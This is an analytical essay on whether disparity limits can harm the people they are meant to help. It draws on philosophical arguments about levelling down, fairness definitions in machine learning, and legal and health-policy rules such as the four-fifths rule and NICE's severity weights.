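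If equal risks are enough for equal treatment, a fair lottery treats everyone equally even though its result is unequal. The economist Peter Diamond used this idea against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and both Ann and Ben will die without it. Society could give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If it is equally good for either to survive, the axioms Harsanyi applied to society imply that the toss is just as good as giving the dose to Ann. The toss seemed better to Diamond because it gives Ben a chance. He concluded that society's preferences need not follow those axioms, which Harsanyi's proof requires.

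Harsanyi replied that a lottery can be useful for preventing favouritism, but that giving someone a chance has no value in itself. He argued that birth had already put people through a great lottery of talents and circumstances, and he did not see what a second one would add. This reply is unlikely to persuade Ben, who was entitled to the same concern as Ann whatever happened at birth.

Broome suggests keeping the axioms by describing outcomes more fully. "Ann survives because she won a fair draw" and "Ann survives because the doctor preferred her" are then different outcomes, and the second includes unfairness to Ben. This lets society prefer the coin toss without breaking any axiom. But the sum must then include unfairness as a harm to Ben, so the theorem can no longer show that a utilitarian should ignore fairness.

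A further objection is that someone who values chances should never stop tossing the coin. Once it has landed for Ann, she has a chance of 1 and Ben has none, just as if the doctor had simply chosen her. The economist Mark Machina illustrated this puzzle in 1989 with a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin, and the losing child asks her to toss again, since she preferred a toss before. Her natural answer is that the child has already had a chance. Diamond can say the same, but he then has to accept that the right decision depends on what happened earlier and not only on what can still happen.

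Parfit's distinction between procedural and substantive justice helps settle when an equal chance is enough. Justice is procedural if it requires only a fair method, such as a lottery for an indivisible good, and substantive if the result must also meet a standard. Parfit imagines that someone is about to share out goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally among the recipients. A person who cares only about avoiding favouritism has no reason to collect the goods and start again, since favouritism didn't cause the inequality, but a person who thinks the inequality is bad in itself does.

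A fair procedure does not seem to be enough when a more equal result is possible. If a country assigned serfdom at birth by a fair lottery, everyone would have the same chance of freedom, but few people would call the result just. The lottery between Ann and Ben is acceptable because no one can divide the dose.

The same reasoning applies to the eight programmes. Suppose the agency tosses a coin to choose between funding only A and only B. It can then expect to save 17 lives in A and 9 in B, and one district will get nothing. Funding two programmes in each district saves 19 and 11 without a lottery, which is better for both. A lottery is easier to defend for the last slot, because the agency can't divide a programme and the other three slots already give each district something.

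Whether an equal chance is fair also depends on what the agency knows. Suppose everyone in B appears to face a 5% risk, and the agency draws lots among them for a preventive treatment. A new test then shows that 100 of them face a risk of 45% and the other 900 a risk of about 0.6%. The average is still 5%, but an equal chance of treatment no longer looks fair to the 100. If the agency could predict exactly who would die, it would have no chances to equalise and would have to decide which results were fair.

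## Can a disparity limit harm the people it is meant to help?

Whether a disparity limit harms the people it is meant to help depends on what they would otherwise have had. In the eight-programme case, the agency funds only A when there is no limit, so any limit that changes the selection leaves B better off than no limit. But tightening the limit can still do harm. Lowering the limit on the gap in lives saved from 8 to 4 saves four fewer people in A and no more in B. Requiring parity leaves a slot unused and saves fewer people in both districts than a limit of 8 does.

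### The levelling-down objection

Parfit used cases like this to argue against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, closing a gap must be good in at least one way, however it closes. A storm that destroyed A's clinics and did nothing for B would then be good in one way. Parfit also imagined a population in which half the people are blind. Blinding the other half would remove the inequality, so anyone who holds this view has to accept that it would be better in one way, though no blind person would gain. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

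Egalitarians usually answer that levelling down makes things worse overall, because they care about people's well-being as well as equality. Suppose the agency treats each life of difference between the groups as half as bad as a death. Lowering the limit from 8 to 4 narrows the gap by four lives, which the agency counts as being as good as saving two lives, but four more people in A die. The net loss is two lives, so the agency keeps the limit at 8.

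Parfit (2012) thinks this answer misses the point, because we should reject a moral theory with implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its final verdicts are sensible. The agency has made the right decision, but Parfit would object that it counted a gain of two lives when nobody gained anything.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world in which everyone is, because it is unfair for some to be blind when others are not. Parfit finds this conclusion absurd. Temkin doesn't think that anyone should blind the sighted, because equality is only one of the things that matter.

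Temkin argues that the objection gets its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He offers two kinds of counterexample. In one, saints fare just as well in one possible afterlife as in another, but sinners fare far better in the second than they deserve. Many people think the second afterlife is worse, even though it is worse for nobody. The other kind involves choices that affect who is born. If a wasteful policy changes when people have children, those born later may have hard lives. But they would not have existed under a more careful policy, so the wasteful one isn't worse for them.

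I don't think either case settles the matter for the agency. People who see no value in punishment for its own sake will not object to the sinners' good luck. The second case arises only when a choice changes who exists. The agency is choosing for the same 2,000 people whatever it does, so someone could keep the Slogan for choices like the agency's. Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan more broadly, arguing that freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue can all be explained by what they do for people, while equality of outcome cannot. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) does not use the Slogan and instead bases the objection on a distinction between ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way and ideals that do not.

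Temkin's better argument is against prioritarians, who would rather give a benefit to a worse-off person than an equal benefit to a better-off one. They too judge outcomes by more than what individuals gain, so Temkin concludes that nobody should swap equality for priority just to escape the objection. This is a fair point about consistency, but prioritarians never see anything good in a change that helps nobody, and whether such a change has anything good about it is the question when a limit goes from 8 to 4.

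Parfit describes another reply for egalitarians who object to unequal treatment but not to inequality as such. They can hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. On this view, the agency has a reason to fund two programmes in each district instead of four in A, but no reason to replace A's best programmes with weaker ones. Temkin would probably give the same advice.

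### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

In 2001 the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published a short proof that the problem extends far beyond equality. Any principle that gives weight to something other than individual welfare will in some cases favour a plan that is worse for everyone. Let Uᵢ(x) be person i's welfare under plan x, and let F(x) be the principle's score for that plan.

1. If F depends on something besides welfare, there must be two plans, x and y, that are equally good for every person but get different scores. Say that F(x) is higher than F(y).
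2. Change y by giving each person a small extra amount of some good that everybody wants, such as money. Everyone is now better off under the changed plan than under x.
3. If a tiny change in the good makes only a tiny change in the score, then for a small enough amount the changed plan still scores less than x. The principle therefore favours x, although everyone would be better off under the other plan.

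For example, suppose the agency can serve each district with a clinic or a visiting nurse, and both suit people equally well, so everyone's welfare is 50 either way. The agency scores a plan by average welfare and adds 2 points if both districts get the same kind of service. Two clinics score 52, while a clinic in A and a nurse in B score 50. Now suppose the second plan is cheaper and the agency shares out the savings, which raises everyone's welfare to 51. The agency still chooses two clinics, because they score 52 and the second plan scores 51, and this leaves everyone worse off.

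The theorem applies to limits on things other than welfare, such as the number of programmes funded or the share of patients treated. It does not apply to a penalty on a gap in welfare, which by Kaplow and Shavell's definition gives weight only to how well off people are. A strict limit on a welfare gap can also favour a plan that is worse for everyone, but this is levelling down and can be shown without the theorem. The theorem shows only that a bad case exists, and an agency might go for decades without having to choose between two clinics and a plan that everybody would prefer.

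One reply is that fairness is part of welfare. If people in B resent getting a nurse when A gets a clinic, the two plans are not equally good for them, and the 2 points should be counted in their welfare. Kaplow and Shavell accept this and would count a taste for fairness like any other taste. The weight on fairness then depends on how much people mind unfairness, and it falls to zero if they don't know about it or have stopped expecting anything better. John Broome suggests that unfairness harms a person whether or not they mind it, which avoids that result. The theorem is still true on Broome's view, but it rules out very little.

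Others deny the assumption in step 3. The legal scholar Howard Chang, who debated Kaplow and Shavell in 2000, argued that a principle can give weight to fairness and still never favour a plan that is worse for everyone, as long as fairness decides only between plans where some people gain and others lose. The agency would then choose two clinics if the savings were zero and switch as soon as they were worth a cent to each person. This sudden switch looks odd, but I find it easier to accept than rejecting a plan that everyone wants.

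### Equal treatment that hurts

Parity can also make people worse off than no rule if what the agency hands out isn't good for everyone who gets it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a drug for cancer patients who are expected to die within a year. Without the drug, a patient loses 0.4 of a healthy year to cancer. With the drug, the patient loses nothing if there are no side effects and 0.8 if there are. For a patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p, the expected loss with the drug is 0.8(1 − p), so the drug is better than no treatment only if p is above one half.

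The hospital treats patients above one half. Fewer minority patients qualify because the trials under-represented their group and side effects are more common in it. Someone who sees only the treatment rates might ask the hospital to equalize them. The hospital would then have to treat minority patients who can expect to be worse off for it, refuse majority patients who would gain, or both.

Suppose each group has 100 patients, and each patient has either a 75% or a 25% chance of avoiding side effects. The better chance applies to 30 patients in the minority and 70 in the majority. The drug's net benefit is 0.2 of a healthy year for a patient with the better chance and −0.2 for a patient with the worse chance.

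| Share treated | Healthy years gained, minority | Healthy years gained, majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the minority, 70% of the majority | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| 30% of each | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 50% of each | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 70% of each | −2 | 14 | 12 |

No common rate helps the minority. At 50%, both groups are worse off than with no rule, and at 70%, the minority is worse off than if the drug did not exist. The hospital could help minority patients a great deal by finding out why they have more side effects or by testing other drugs on them.

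Baumann prefers a rule that makes the worse-off group's expected welfare as high as possible, which in this example leaves the original plan unchanged. The thesis also suggests requiring equal benefit only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be with no rule. (The text has "better off", which must be a slip.) That condition prevents levelling down, but when the budget is fixed it may also block any other change. In the eight-programme case, 34 lives are saved in A with no rule, and every plan that helps B saves fewer in A.

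*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) treats levelling down as a general fault of fairness rules that compare groups, and proposes minimum rates for each group instead. Suppose a screening test finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. The clinic could satisfy a parity rule by missing more cancers in the first group, but to meet a minimum of 80% for both groups it would have to find more in the second.

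### Rules that waste places

The drug example depends on a treatment that can do harm, but Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, found waste in a setting where selection harms nobody. They imagined 100,000 applicants to a college that can see only their race and test score. One racial group has had fewer educational opportunities, so its members are on average less prepared and score lower. Everyone with a say in admissions wants more graduates. They differ only in how much they value admitting more students from the disadvantaged group, and none of them opposes it.

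Nilforoshan and colleagues worked out the best admissions policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. They call the policies that met the fairness definitions "dominated", because everyone with a say would prefer the alternative.

One of the definitions, counterfactual equalized odds, sets two conditions. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college must admit the same share of each group, and it must do the same among those who would not graduate. Efficient policies have one cut-off per group. The condition on future graduates determines one group's cut-off from the other's, and the number of places then determines both. The condition on non-graduates can therefore hold only by coincidence, and Nilforoshan and colleagues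 prove that it fails for almost every possible population.

In a hypothetical example, a college has 130 places, and each of two groups has 100 stronger and 100 weaker applicants.

| | Group X, stronger (80% would graduate) | Group X, weaker (40%) | Group Y, stronger (60%) | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 65 | 5 | 60 | 90 |
| Alternative | 68 | 0 | 62 | 91.6 |

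Under the first policy, the college admits 45% of future graduates and 20% of future non-graduates in each group, as the definition requires. But to do this it has to admit five of X's weaker applicants while turning away 35 of X's stronger ones. It admits none of Y's weaker applicants under either policy. If the college gives those five places to stronger applicants, three from X and two from Y, it gets more graduates and more students from Y.

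Another definition, counterfactual fairness, comes from a 2017 paper by Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva. It requires that an applicant's chance of admission stay the same if the applicant's race is changed in a causal model, along with everything race affects, including the test score. In the imaginary college, only a lottery with equal odds for all meets this requirement.

To see why, suppose the applicant with the highest chance of admission has a 70% chance. The model can't predict exactly what this person would have scored as a member of the other group, so it gives a range of possible scores. The applicant's 70% must equal the average chance of admission over that range. Nobody has more than a 70% chance, so the average can be 70% only if everyone in the range has a 70% chance. If the range includes every score, then everyone in the other group has a 70% chance. Applying the same argument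 to a member of that group shows that everyone in the applicant's own group does too.

The argument doesn't hold if race shifts everyone's score by exactly the same number of points, because the college can then use two cut-offs that many points apart. Real effects are unlikely to be so uniform, though. More information doesn't necessarily help the college. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

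Nilforoshan and colleagues write that such definitions may harm the groups they were meant to protect. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it compares each policy with the best alternatives, not with what the college would do without a rule, and judges policies by the aims of the people who run admissions. A rejected applicant might well prefer the lottery. But adopting one of these definitions is a poor way to admit more disadvantaged students who go on to graduate.

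### Equal errors and worse prices

In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) study a seller who estimates how strongly demand in each of two groups responds to price, and then sets a separate price for each. A common fairness rule in machine learning would require the two estimates to be equally accurate. The seller has already made each error as small as the data allow, so the only way to equalise the errors is to level down by making the better estimate worse.

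The seller can spoil an estimate in either direction, and one direction hurts customers while the other helps them. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, 100 people would take it for free, and each $1 increase in price loses 10 of them. The best price is $5, which brings in $250. Buyers also gain $125 in consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they pay. A seller who thinks each $1 increase loses only 8 customers charges $6.25, and the surplus falls to $70. One who thinks it loses 12 charges $4.17, and the surplus rises to $170. If the seller is equally likely to make either mistake, the expected surplus is about $120 and the expected profit about $239, so both sides lose on average. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that if the seller chooses the direction at random, expected consumer surplus and total welfare both fall when the rule first binds.

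They also tested rules on survey data about a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, with customers grouped by income. When the rule required similar take-up in both income groups, building that requirement into the estimates gave less profit, consumer surplus and total welfare than applying it when setting prices. This compares two ways of being fair, so it doesn't show that fairness itself made anyone worse off. In their simple model, a rule that protects the worst-off customers can raise profit, consumer surplus and total welfare under some conditions.

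### Choosing the fairest efficient plan

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose a fix that works for any measure of unfairness. The decision-maker first discards every plan that could be improved for one group without making the other worse off, then picks the fairest remaining plan.

In Viviano and Bradic's simplest example, everyone in two groups gains from treatment, but one group gains more. Treating nobody gives a gap of zero, so a decision-maker who cares only about the gap could choose to treat nobody. For illustration, suppose each group has 100 people, treatment adds two years of life in the first group and six in the second, and there are 160 treatment places. The decision-maker could equalise the average gain at two years by treating everyone in the first group and a third of the second, which would leave about 27 places empty. Under Viviano and Bradic's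 rule, those places have to go to the second group. The average gains are then 2 years and 3.6 years, and the decision-maker accepts the gap because closing it would help nobody.

In the eight-programme case, the first step keeps only the five plans that are best for some weight on B. It removes the plans at limits of 4 and zero, along with every other plan that levels down. The smallest remaining gap is five lives, so the agency saves 10 lives in A and 15 in B. Drawing lots for the last slot would bring the expected gap to zero without waste.

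The order of the two steps matters. Viviano and Bradic also state their rule as a way of comparing any two plans. If one plan is better for one group and no worse for the other, choose it; otherwise, choose the fairer plan. They assume that these preferences are consistent, but in this case they form a cycle. The plan that saves 19 and 11 beats the one that saves 15 and 11, because it is better for A and no worse for B. The plan that saves 15 and 11 beats the one that saves 10 and 15, because its gap is four instead of five. The plan that saves 10 and 15 beats the one that saves 19 and 11, because its gap is five instead of eight. The agency avoids the cycle only by discarding the wasteful plans before it compares gaps.

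The repair does not settle the largest question, how to measure unfairness. Viviano and Bradic deliberately do not specify a measure, and the plan changes completely depending on which measure is used.

| What the agency wants to be as small as possible | Lives saved in A | Lives saved in B | Total | Implied weight on a life in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in how far each district falls short of its best | 27 | 6 | 33 | 1.17 to 1.6 |
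| Gap in programmes funded | 19 | 11 | 30 | 1.6 to 2.25 |
| Gap in lives saved | 10 | 15 | 25 | 2.25 to 3.33 |
| A's lead in lives saved | 0 | 18 | 18 | above 3.33 |

The last row may look perverse, but the advantaged group's lead is one of the disparity measures that Viviano and Bradic suggest, along with the absolute size of the gap. They count it as an advantage that their method needs no weights chosen in advance, because such weights would be hard to justify to the public. I am not convinced, because an official who picks the measure also picks the weight, though less visibly.

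The method also sets no limit on how much total benefit can be given up for fairness. If every programme in A saved twice as many lives, the fairest efficient plan would still be one programme in A and three in B, which would save 35 lives when the agency could save 68. The first step uses only group averages, so a plan that passes it may still harm some members of both groups.

Viviano and Bradic tested their method on the entrepreneurship course that Bian and colleagues also used, with at most 150 places. About a quarter of the finalists were women. The table shows the estimated shares of women and men who would go on to work in a start-up.

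| Rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total, may consider sex | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Largest total, may not consider sex | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| The same, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Fairest efficient plan, by men's lead in the chance of a place | 43.2% | 22.4% |
| Fairest efficient plan, by the size of the gap in chances | 43.3% | 20.8% |

Of the first three rules, the third has the strictest fairness requirement, yet it is worse for both women and men than the first, mostly because it can't consider sex. Among the rules that ignore sex, the extra requirement worked as intended, raising the women's rate by about four points and lowering the men's by two. If the law forbids the college from considering sex, the first rule isn't available and the third is efficient. Viviano and Bradic allow for this by looking for efficient plans only among those the law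 permits.

The last two rules imply extreme weights. A method that counts everyone equally puts 27% of the weight on women, their share of the finalists. The last rule puts 92% on women, so it counts a gain for one woman more than 30 times as much as the same gain for a man. This figure is rough because several weights can lead to the same plan, but few officials would publicly defend anything near it.

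### The case for strict parity

The best argument for a simple rule of equal shares is that people can check it. Anyone can count four programmes and see whether two went to each district. To check a limit on the disparity in lives saved, they would have to examine the estimates behind it, which can be very weak. For instance, the delivery costs in Waters and colleagues' study of pneumonia treatment came from one unpublished report.

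Equal shares also remove the suspicion of favouritism, even when the official is honest. Parfit gives this as a reason for dividing publicly owned goods equally. Elmachtoub and colleagues make a similar point about prices. Customers and regulators can see directly when two groups pay different prices, which may be why the law sometimes targets price gaps. New York, for example, has banned charging different prices for similar products on the basis of gender since 2020.

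A count is also hard to manipulate. Suppose the agency follows Viviano and Bradic's rule and aims for the smallest gap in lives saved, and an official who favours A halves all the estimates for A's programmes. Funding two programmes in each district now appears to give the smallest gap, with 9.5 lives saved in A and 11 in B. The agency therefore funds two programmes in A instead of one, which saves nine more lives in A and four fewer in B. Under a rule of two programmes each, halving the estimates would not change the allocation.

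Honest estimates can be wrong too, and equal shares limit the damage. If A's programmes save only half as many lives as the agency believes, funding all four of them saves 17 lives, while funding two in each district saves 20.5. Strict parity in programmes therefore saves 3.5 more lives if the estimates are that wrong, but four fewer if they are right. On these numbers, the agency would need to think an error of that size slightly more likely than not before it could expect parity to save more lives. A smaller chance of error would be enough to justify parity if the agency also valued the trust that a simple rule brings.

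These arguments support parity in things people can count, such as programmes, money or doses, but not parity in lives saved, which depends on the same disputed estimates as any other rule about benefit. In the eight-programme case, the levelling-down objection applies to parity in lives saved, which leaves a slot empty, but not to parity in programmes, because no other plan saves more people in one district without saving fewer in the other.

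Parity in countable things can still do harm, as it did with the cancer drug. An official can comply by funding the weakest programmes in the district they care less about, and an agency can comply by giving nobody anything. In the early 1960s, after a court ruled against segregation in its public facilities, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its swimming pools instead of opening them to everyone. The US Supreme Court held in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) that this did not deny Black residents equal protection, since the closure applied to all. A parity rule that also required the city to keep the pools open would have prevented the closure.

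## Who should set the limit, and at what level?

Every disparity limit except parity requires someone to choose a number and justify it, for example by explaining why the gap may be 8 lives and not 4 or 18. None of the moral arguments produces a figure. In practice, decision-makers have asked people how much total benefit they would give up to narrow the gap, adopted a fixed number in law or policy, or used a formula that favours the worst-off until the loss to others becomes too large.

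### Asking people

Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors designed their study of court rides so that survey answers could be used directly in the rule that allocates the rides. The final version, published in 2024, used 65,193 court dates from Santa Clara County and a hypothetical budget of $50,000 a year. Giving rides to the clients whose chance of appearing rose most per dollar meant spending an average of $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. The preprint, which had fewer records and a larger budget, showed a similar gap. Both versions assume that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, which is generous, since the preprint cites evidence that untargeted rides may not improve attendance.

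Their rule gives each policy π a score:

U(π) = E[r] − Σ λ_g |E[c | g] − E[c]|.

r is the value of what happens to a client, c is the cost of any ride the client gets, and the sum runs over the groups g. The second part penalizes unequal spending between groups, and λ_g is how much the agency minds the inequality.

An invented example shows how a preference becomes a value of λ. Suppose there are 5,000 white and 5,000 Black clients. Without a ride, each has a 75% chance of appearing in court. A ride costs $10 for the 3,000 white and 1,000 Black clients who live near the courthouse, and $20 for everyone else. The budget is $50,000.

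| Aim | Spent on white clients | Spent on Black clients | Rides for white clients | Rides for Black clients | Extra appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | $30,000 | $20,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,125 |
| Equal spending | $25,000 | $25,000 | 2,500 | 1,750 | 1,063 |
| Equal numbers of rides | $20,000 | $30,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Equal spending closes a gap of $2 per client and loses about 62 appearances, or 31 for each dollar of the gap closed. If r counts only appearances and both groups have the same λ, equal spending scores higher once λ is above roughly 0.003. Choosing the second row over the first therefore implies a λ of at least that size, just as choosing a plan implies a weight.

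For the survey, Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors described a similar imaginary place, where Black clients live farther from court on average. They worked out the frontier, drew five options from it and asked 297 Americans, recruited to resemble the adult population in sex, age and ethnicity, to choose one. The vast majority accepted fewer court appearances so that the agency would spend more on Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans preferred roughly equal spending, but views varied widely within each party. In an earlier round reported in the preprint, 136 people chose how to split the rides instead of the money. They also chose a roughly equal split on average, though Democrats more often went past parity.

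"About half" means something different in each of the two rounds. In the invented case, splitting the money evenly results in 62 fewer appearances, while splitting the rides evenly results in 125 fewer. A respondent drawn to an even split may not notice whether the question is about money or rides.

The position of parity among the options may also have influenced the answers. Parity was third of five, and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a range. The researchers reversed the order for a random half of the respondents, which guards against a habit of picking the first option, but parity stayed in the middle either way. A survey with parity at one end would show how much this matters.

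Other surveys have found similar results. Digital Government Hub's *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* summarises a study by Koenecke and colleagues of advertisements for GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food assistance. Advertising to Spanish speakers cost more per enrolment, so a campaign that sought the most enrolments per dollar reached few Spanish speakers. The researchers surveyed 1,532 Americans about this trade-off, and respondents generally preferred fewer total enrolments if more Spanish speakers enrolled.

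In 1996, the physician Peter Ubel and his colleagues gave people a starker choice. A health system could screen everyone for colon cancer with a cheap test and save 1,000 lives, or spend the same money on a better test for half the population and save 1,100. Among those asked, 56% of prospective jurors, 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision-making chose the cheap test for everyone. Most who chose it gave fairness as their reason.

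That result is hard to interpret. If the system chose the half by lot, everyone would have a 10% better chance of being saved under the better test. In that case, most jurors picked the plan that was worse for everyone before the draw. Some may have doubted that the lot would be fair, or not wanted anyone to be told there was no test for them. Others may not have done the calculation. A count of answers can't separate these reasons, and an agency should respond differently to each.

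Surveys can also show which measure of inequality best matches people's judgements. When people judge whole allocations as a planner would, scores that combine effectiveness with equity predict their choices better than scores based on either alone. People favour equity more than researchers expected, provided that effectiveness doesn't fall much. Measures based on the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between all pairs of people divided by twice the average amount, match people's judgements best. Max-min matches less well, although it is popular in the literature.

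One common score of this kind multiplies the total by one minus the Gini coefficient. In the eight-programme case, the score for lives saved in districts A and B is 17 for funding only A, 22.5 for the plan that saves 27 and 6, 26 for two programmes in each district, and 22.5 for the plan that saves 10 and 15. An agency using this score would fund two programmes in each district.

Even with a perfect survey, the agency would still have to choose the limit. People disagree, and the average of their answers may be a level that few of them chose. The people who answered the court-ride survey were also not the clients who risk jail. The most serious problem is that a majority can be wrong about how to treat a minority. If most respondents had wanted to spend less on Black clients than maximizing the total benefit required, few people would think the public defender had to comply. The answers are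 therefore advice about where to set the limit, within bounds that the respondents didn't vote on.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known American limit comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If the share of applicants an employer selects from any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four fifths of the share from the most successful group, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the limit, but hiring 48 women would meet it.

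According to Dan Biddle, an American specialist in employment testing, the 80% figure was a compromise between 70% and 90% reached by a Californian advisory committee in the early 1970s. It was not derived from a theory of fairness. When numbers are small, a single hire can change the result. If 5 of 10 men get a job, the employer passes if 4 of 10 women do and fails if only 3 do. The guidelines allow for this, since the agencies may overlook a difference that exceeds the limit if it rests on a few people, and may act on one within the limit if it is statistically and practically significant.

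An employer that fails the four-fifths test may keep its hiring method if it can defend it, so the four-fifths rule isn't strictly a disparity limit, which would forbid every plan with a larger gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, provides for disparate-impact liability, which lets a worker challenge a practice that causes a disparity even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by naming an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

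An employer can get into legal trouble by treating the four-fifths rule as a limit. In New Haven, Connecticut, 64% of white firefighters and 37.5% of Black and Hispanic firefighters passed a promotion exam for captain, a ratio of 59%. The city threw out the results, along with those of a similar exam for lieutenants, and promoted nobody. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, because a ratio below four-fifths alone didn't give the city strong enough grounds to think it would lose a lawsuit over the exams.

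The rule's standing has weakened quickly since April 2025, when President Trump signed an order to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.

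The EEOC has since moved to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had reached the White House for review. The statute has not changed, the opinion does not have the force of law, and workers can still bring their own claims under Title VII or state law, so employers still have reason to calculate the ratio.

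The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that the guidelines allow liability for unequal results alone and so push employers to hire by race. The objection has some merit, because a threshold that can trigger an investigation can work as a limit even if it wasn't intended as one. The employer with 45 women in the example can avoid an investigation by hiring three more, without checking whether its test is any good.

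Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She thinks a screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel also wants employers to be free to use job-related tests, so the disagreement is over who has to prove what. Under the office's opinion, as Ogletree Deakins describes it, aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are presumed job-related, and workers must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. Burrows points out that automated hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. A worker turned down by such a system would struggle to identify the practice at fault. In such cases a ratio is most useful as a signal that the employer, who has the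 records, should explain the result.

Nobody can apply these limits without counts by group. The EEOC also proposes to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforce. Outsiders could then no longer tell whether an employer was near four fifths or far below it.

### When the law forbids separate cut-offs

A second body of law restricts how a decision-maker may meet a limit. With a fixed budget, setting a separate cut-off for each group usually loses the least total benefit. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, and similar restrictions apply to credit. A health agency has much more freedom to set separate cut-offs for two districts, because a district isn't a protected group, although a court might look harder if district lines closely followed race.

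Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, accept the ban and look for the best single cut-off. Their method scores each possible cut-off by a weighted combination of the high-risk people it misses, the low-risk people it selects and the gap between groups in the share of high-risk people found. If the best cut-off would select more people than the budget covers, the method raises it until the budget is enough. In tests on three datasets, the budget fixed the final cut-off in more than 80% of the configurations, and in those the weights made no difference.

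They conclude that capacity dominates ethical priorities, but this result depends heavily on the single cut-off. Suppose a clinic has 25 places and ranks 100 patients in one list. Whether the weights favour treating 40 patients or 30, the clinic treats the top 25. The weight on equality can change the outcome only by making the clinic leave places empty. In the eight-programme case, a single cut-off and four slots likewise mean that all the money goes to A. An agency in that position has to change something other than the cut-off, such as the cost of serving the group that is behind or the accuracy of the score that ranks people.

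### Severity weights in England

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service should fund, sets fixed numbers for a different gap. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. For each condition, it estimates how many QALYs patients can expect with current care and subtracts this from the number the general population of the same age and sex can expect. The result is the absolute shortfall. The proportional shortfall is the absolute shortfall divided by the general population's expected QALYs.

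| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 | Less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. This matters for older people, because someone who could expect only 5 more QALYs in average health cannot have an absolute shortfall of 12. But if they have 0.7 QALYs left, their proportional shortfall is 86%, which gives a weight of 1.2.

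NICE's limit has normally been £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In a December 2025 deal with the United States on medicine prices, the British government agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000. The next table uses £30,000, which lies in both ranges. It compares four conditions whose patients could expect 20 QALYs if they were in average health. In each case, a new treatment would add one QALY.

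| QALYs expected with current care | Absolute shortfall | Weight | Most NICE would pay for the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 11.9 | 1 | £30,000 |
| 7.9 | 12.1 | 1.2 | £36,000 |
| 2.1 | 17.9 | 1.2 | £36,000 |
| 1.9 | 18.1 | 1.7 | £51,000 |

NICE would therefore pay for a £45,000 treatment for the last group but not for the third, though the groups differ by a fifth of a QALY, which is well within the error of such estimates. This gives companies a strong reason to dispute the difference. Progress can also count against patients, because a cheap drug that gave the last group an extra 0.2 QALYs would reduce the most NICE would pay for the next treatment by £15,000.

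A weight that rose smoothly would avoid the jumps. If it rose evenly from 1 at a shortfall of 10 to 1.7 at a shortfall of 20, the first two groups in the table would qualify for treatments costing up to £33,990 and £34,410. The bands are easier to explain, but that seems a weak reason to let a small difference in shortfall make a large difference to which treatments qualify.

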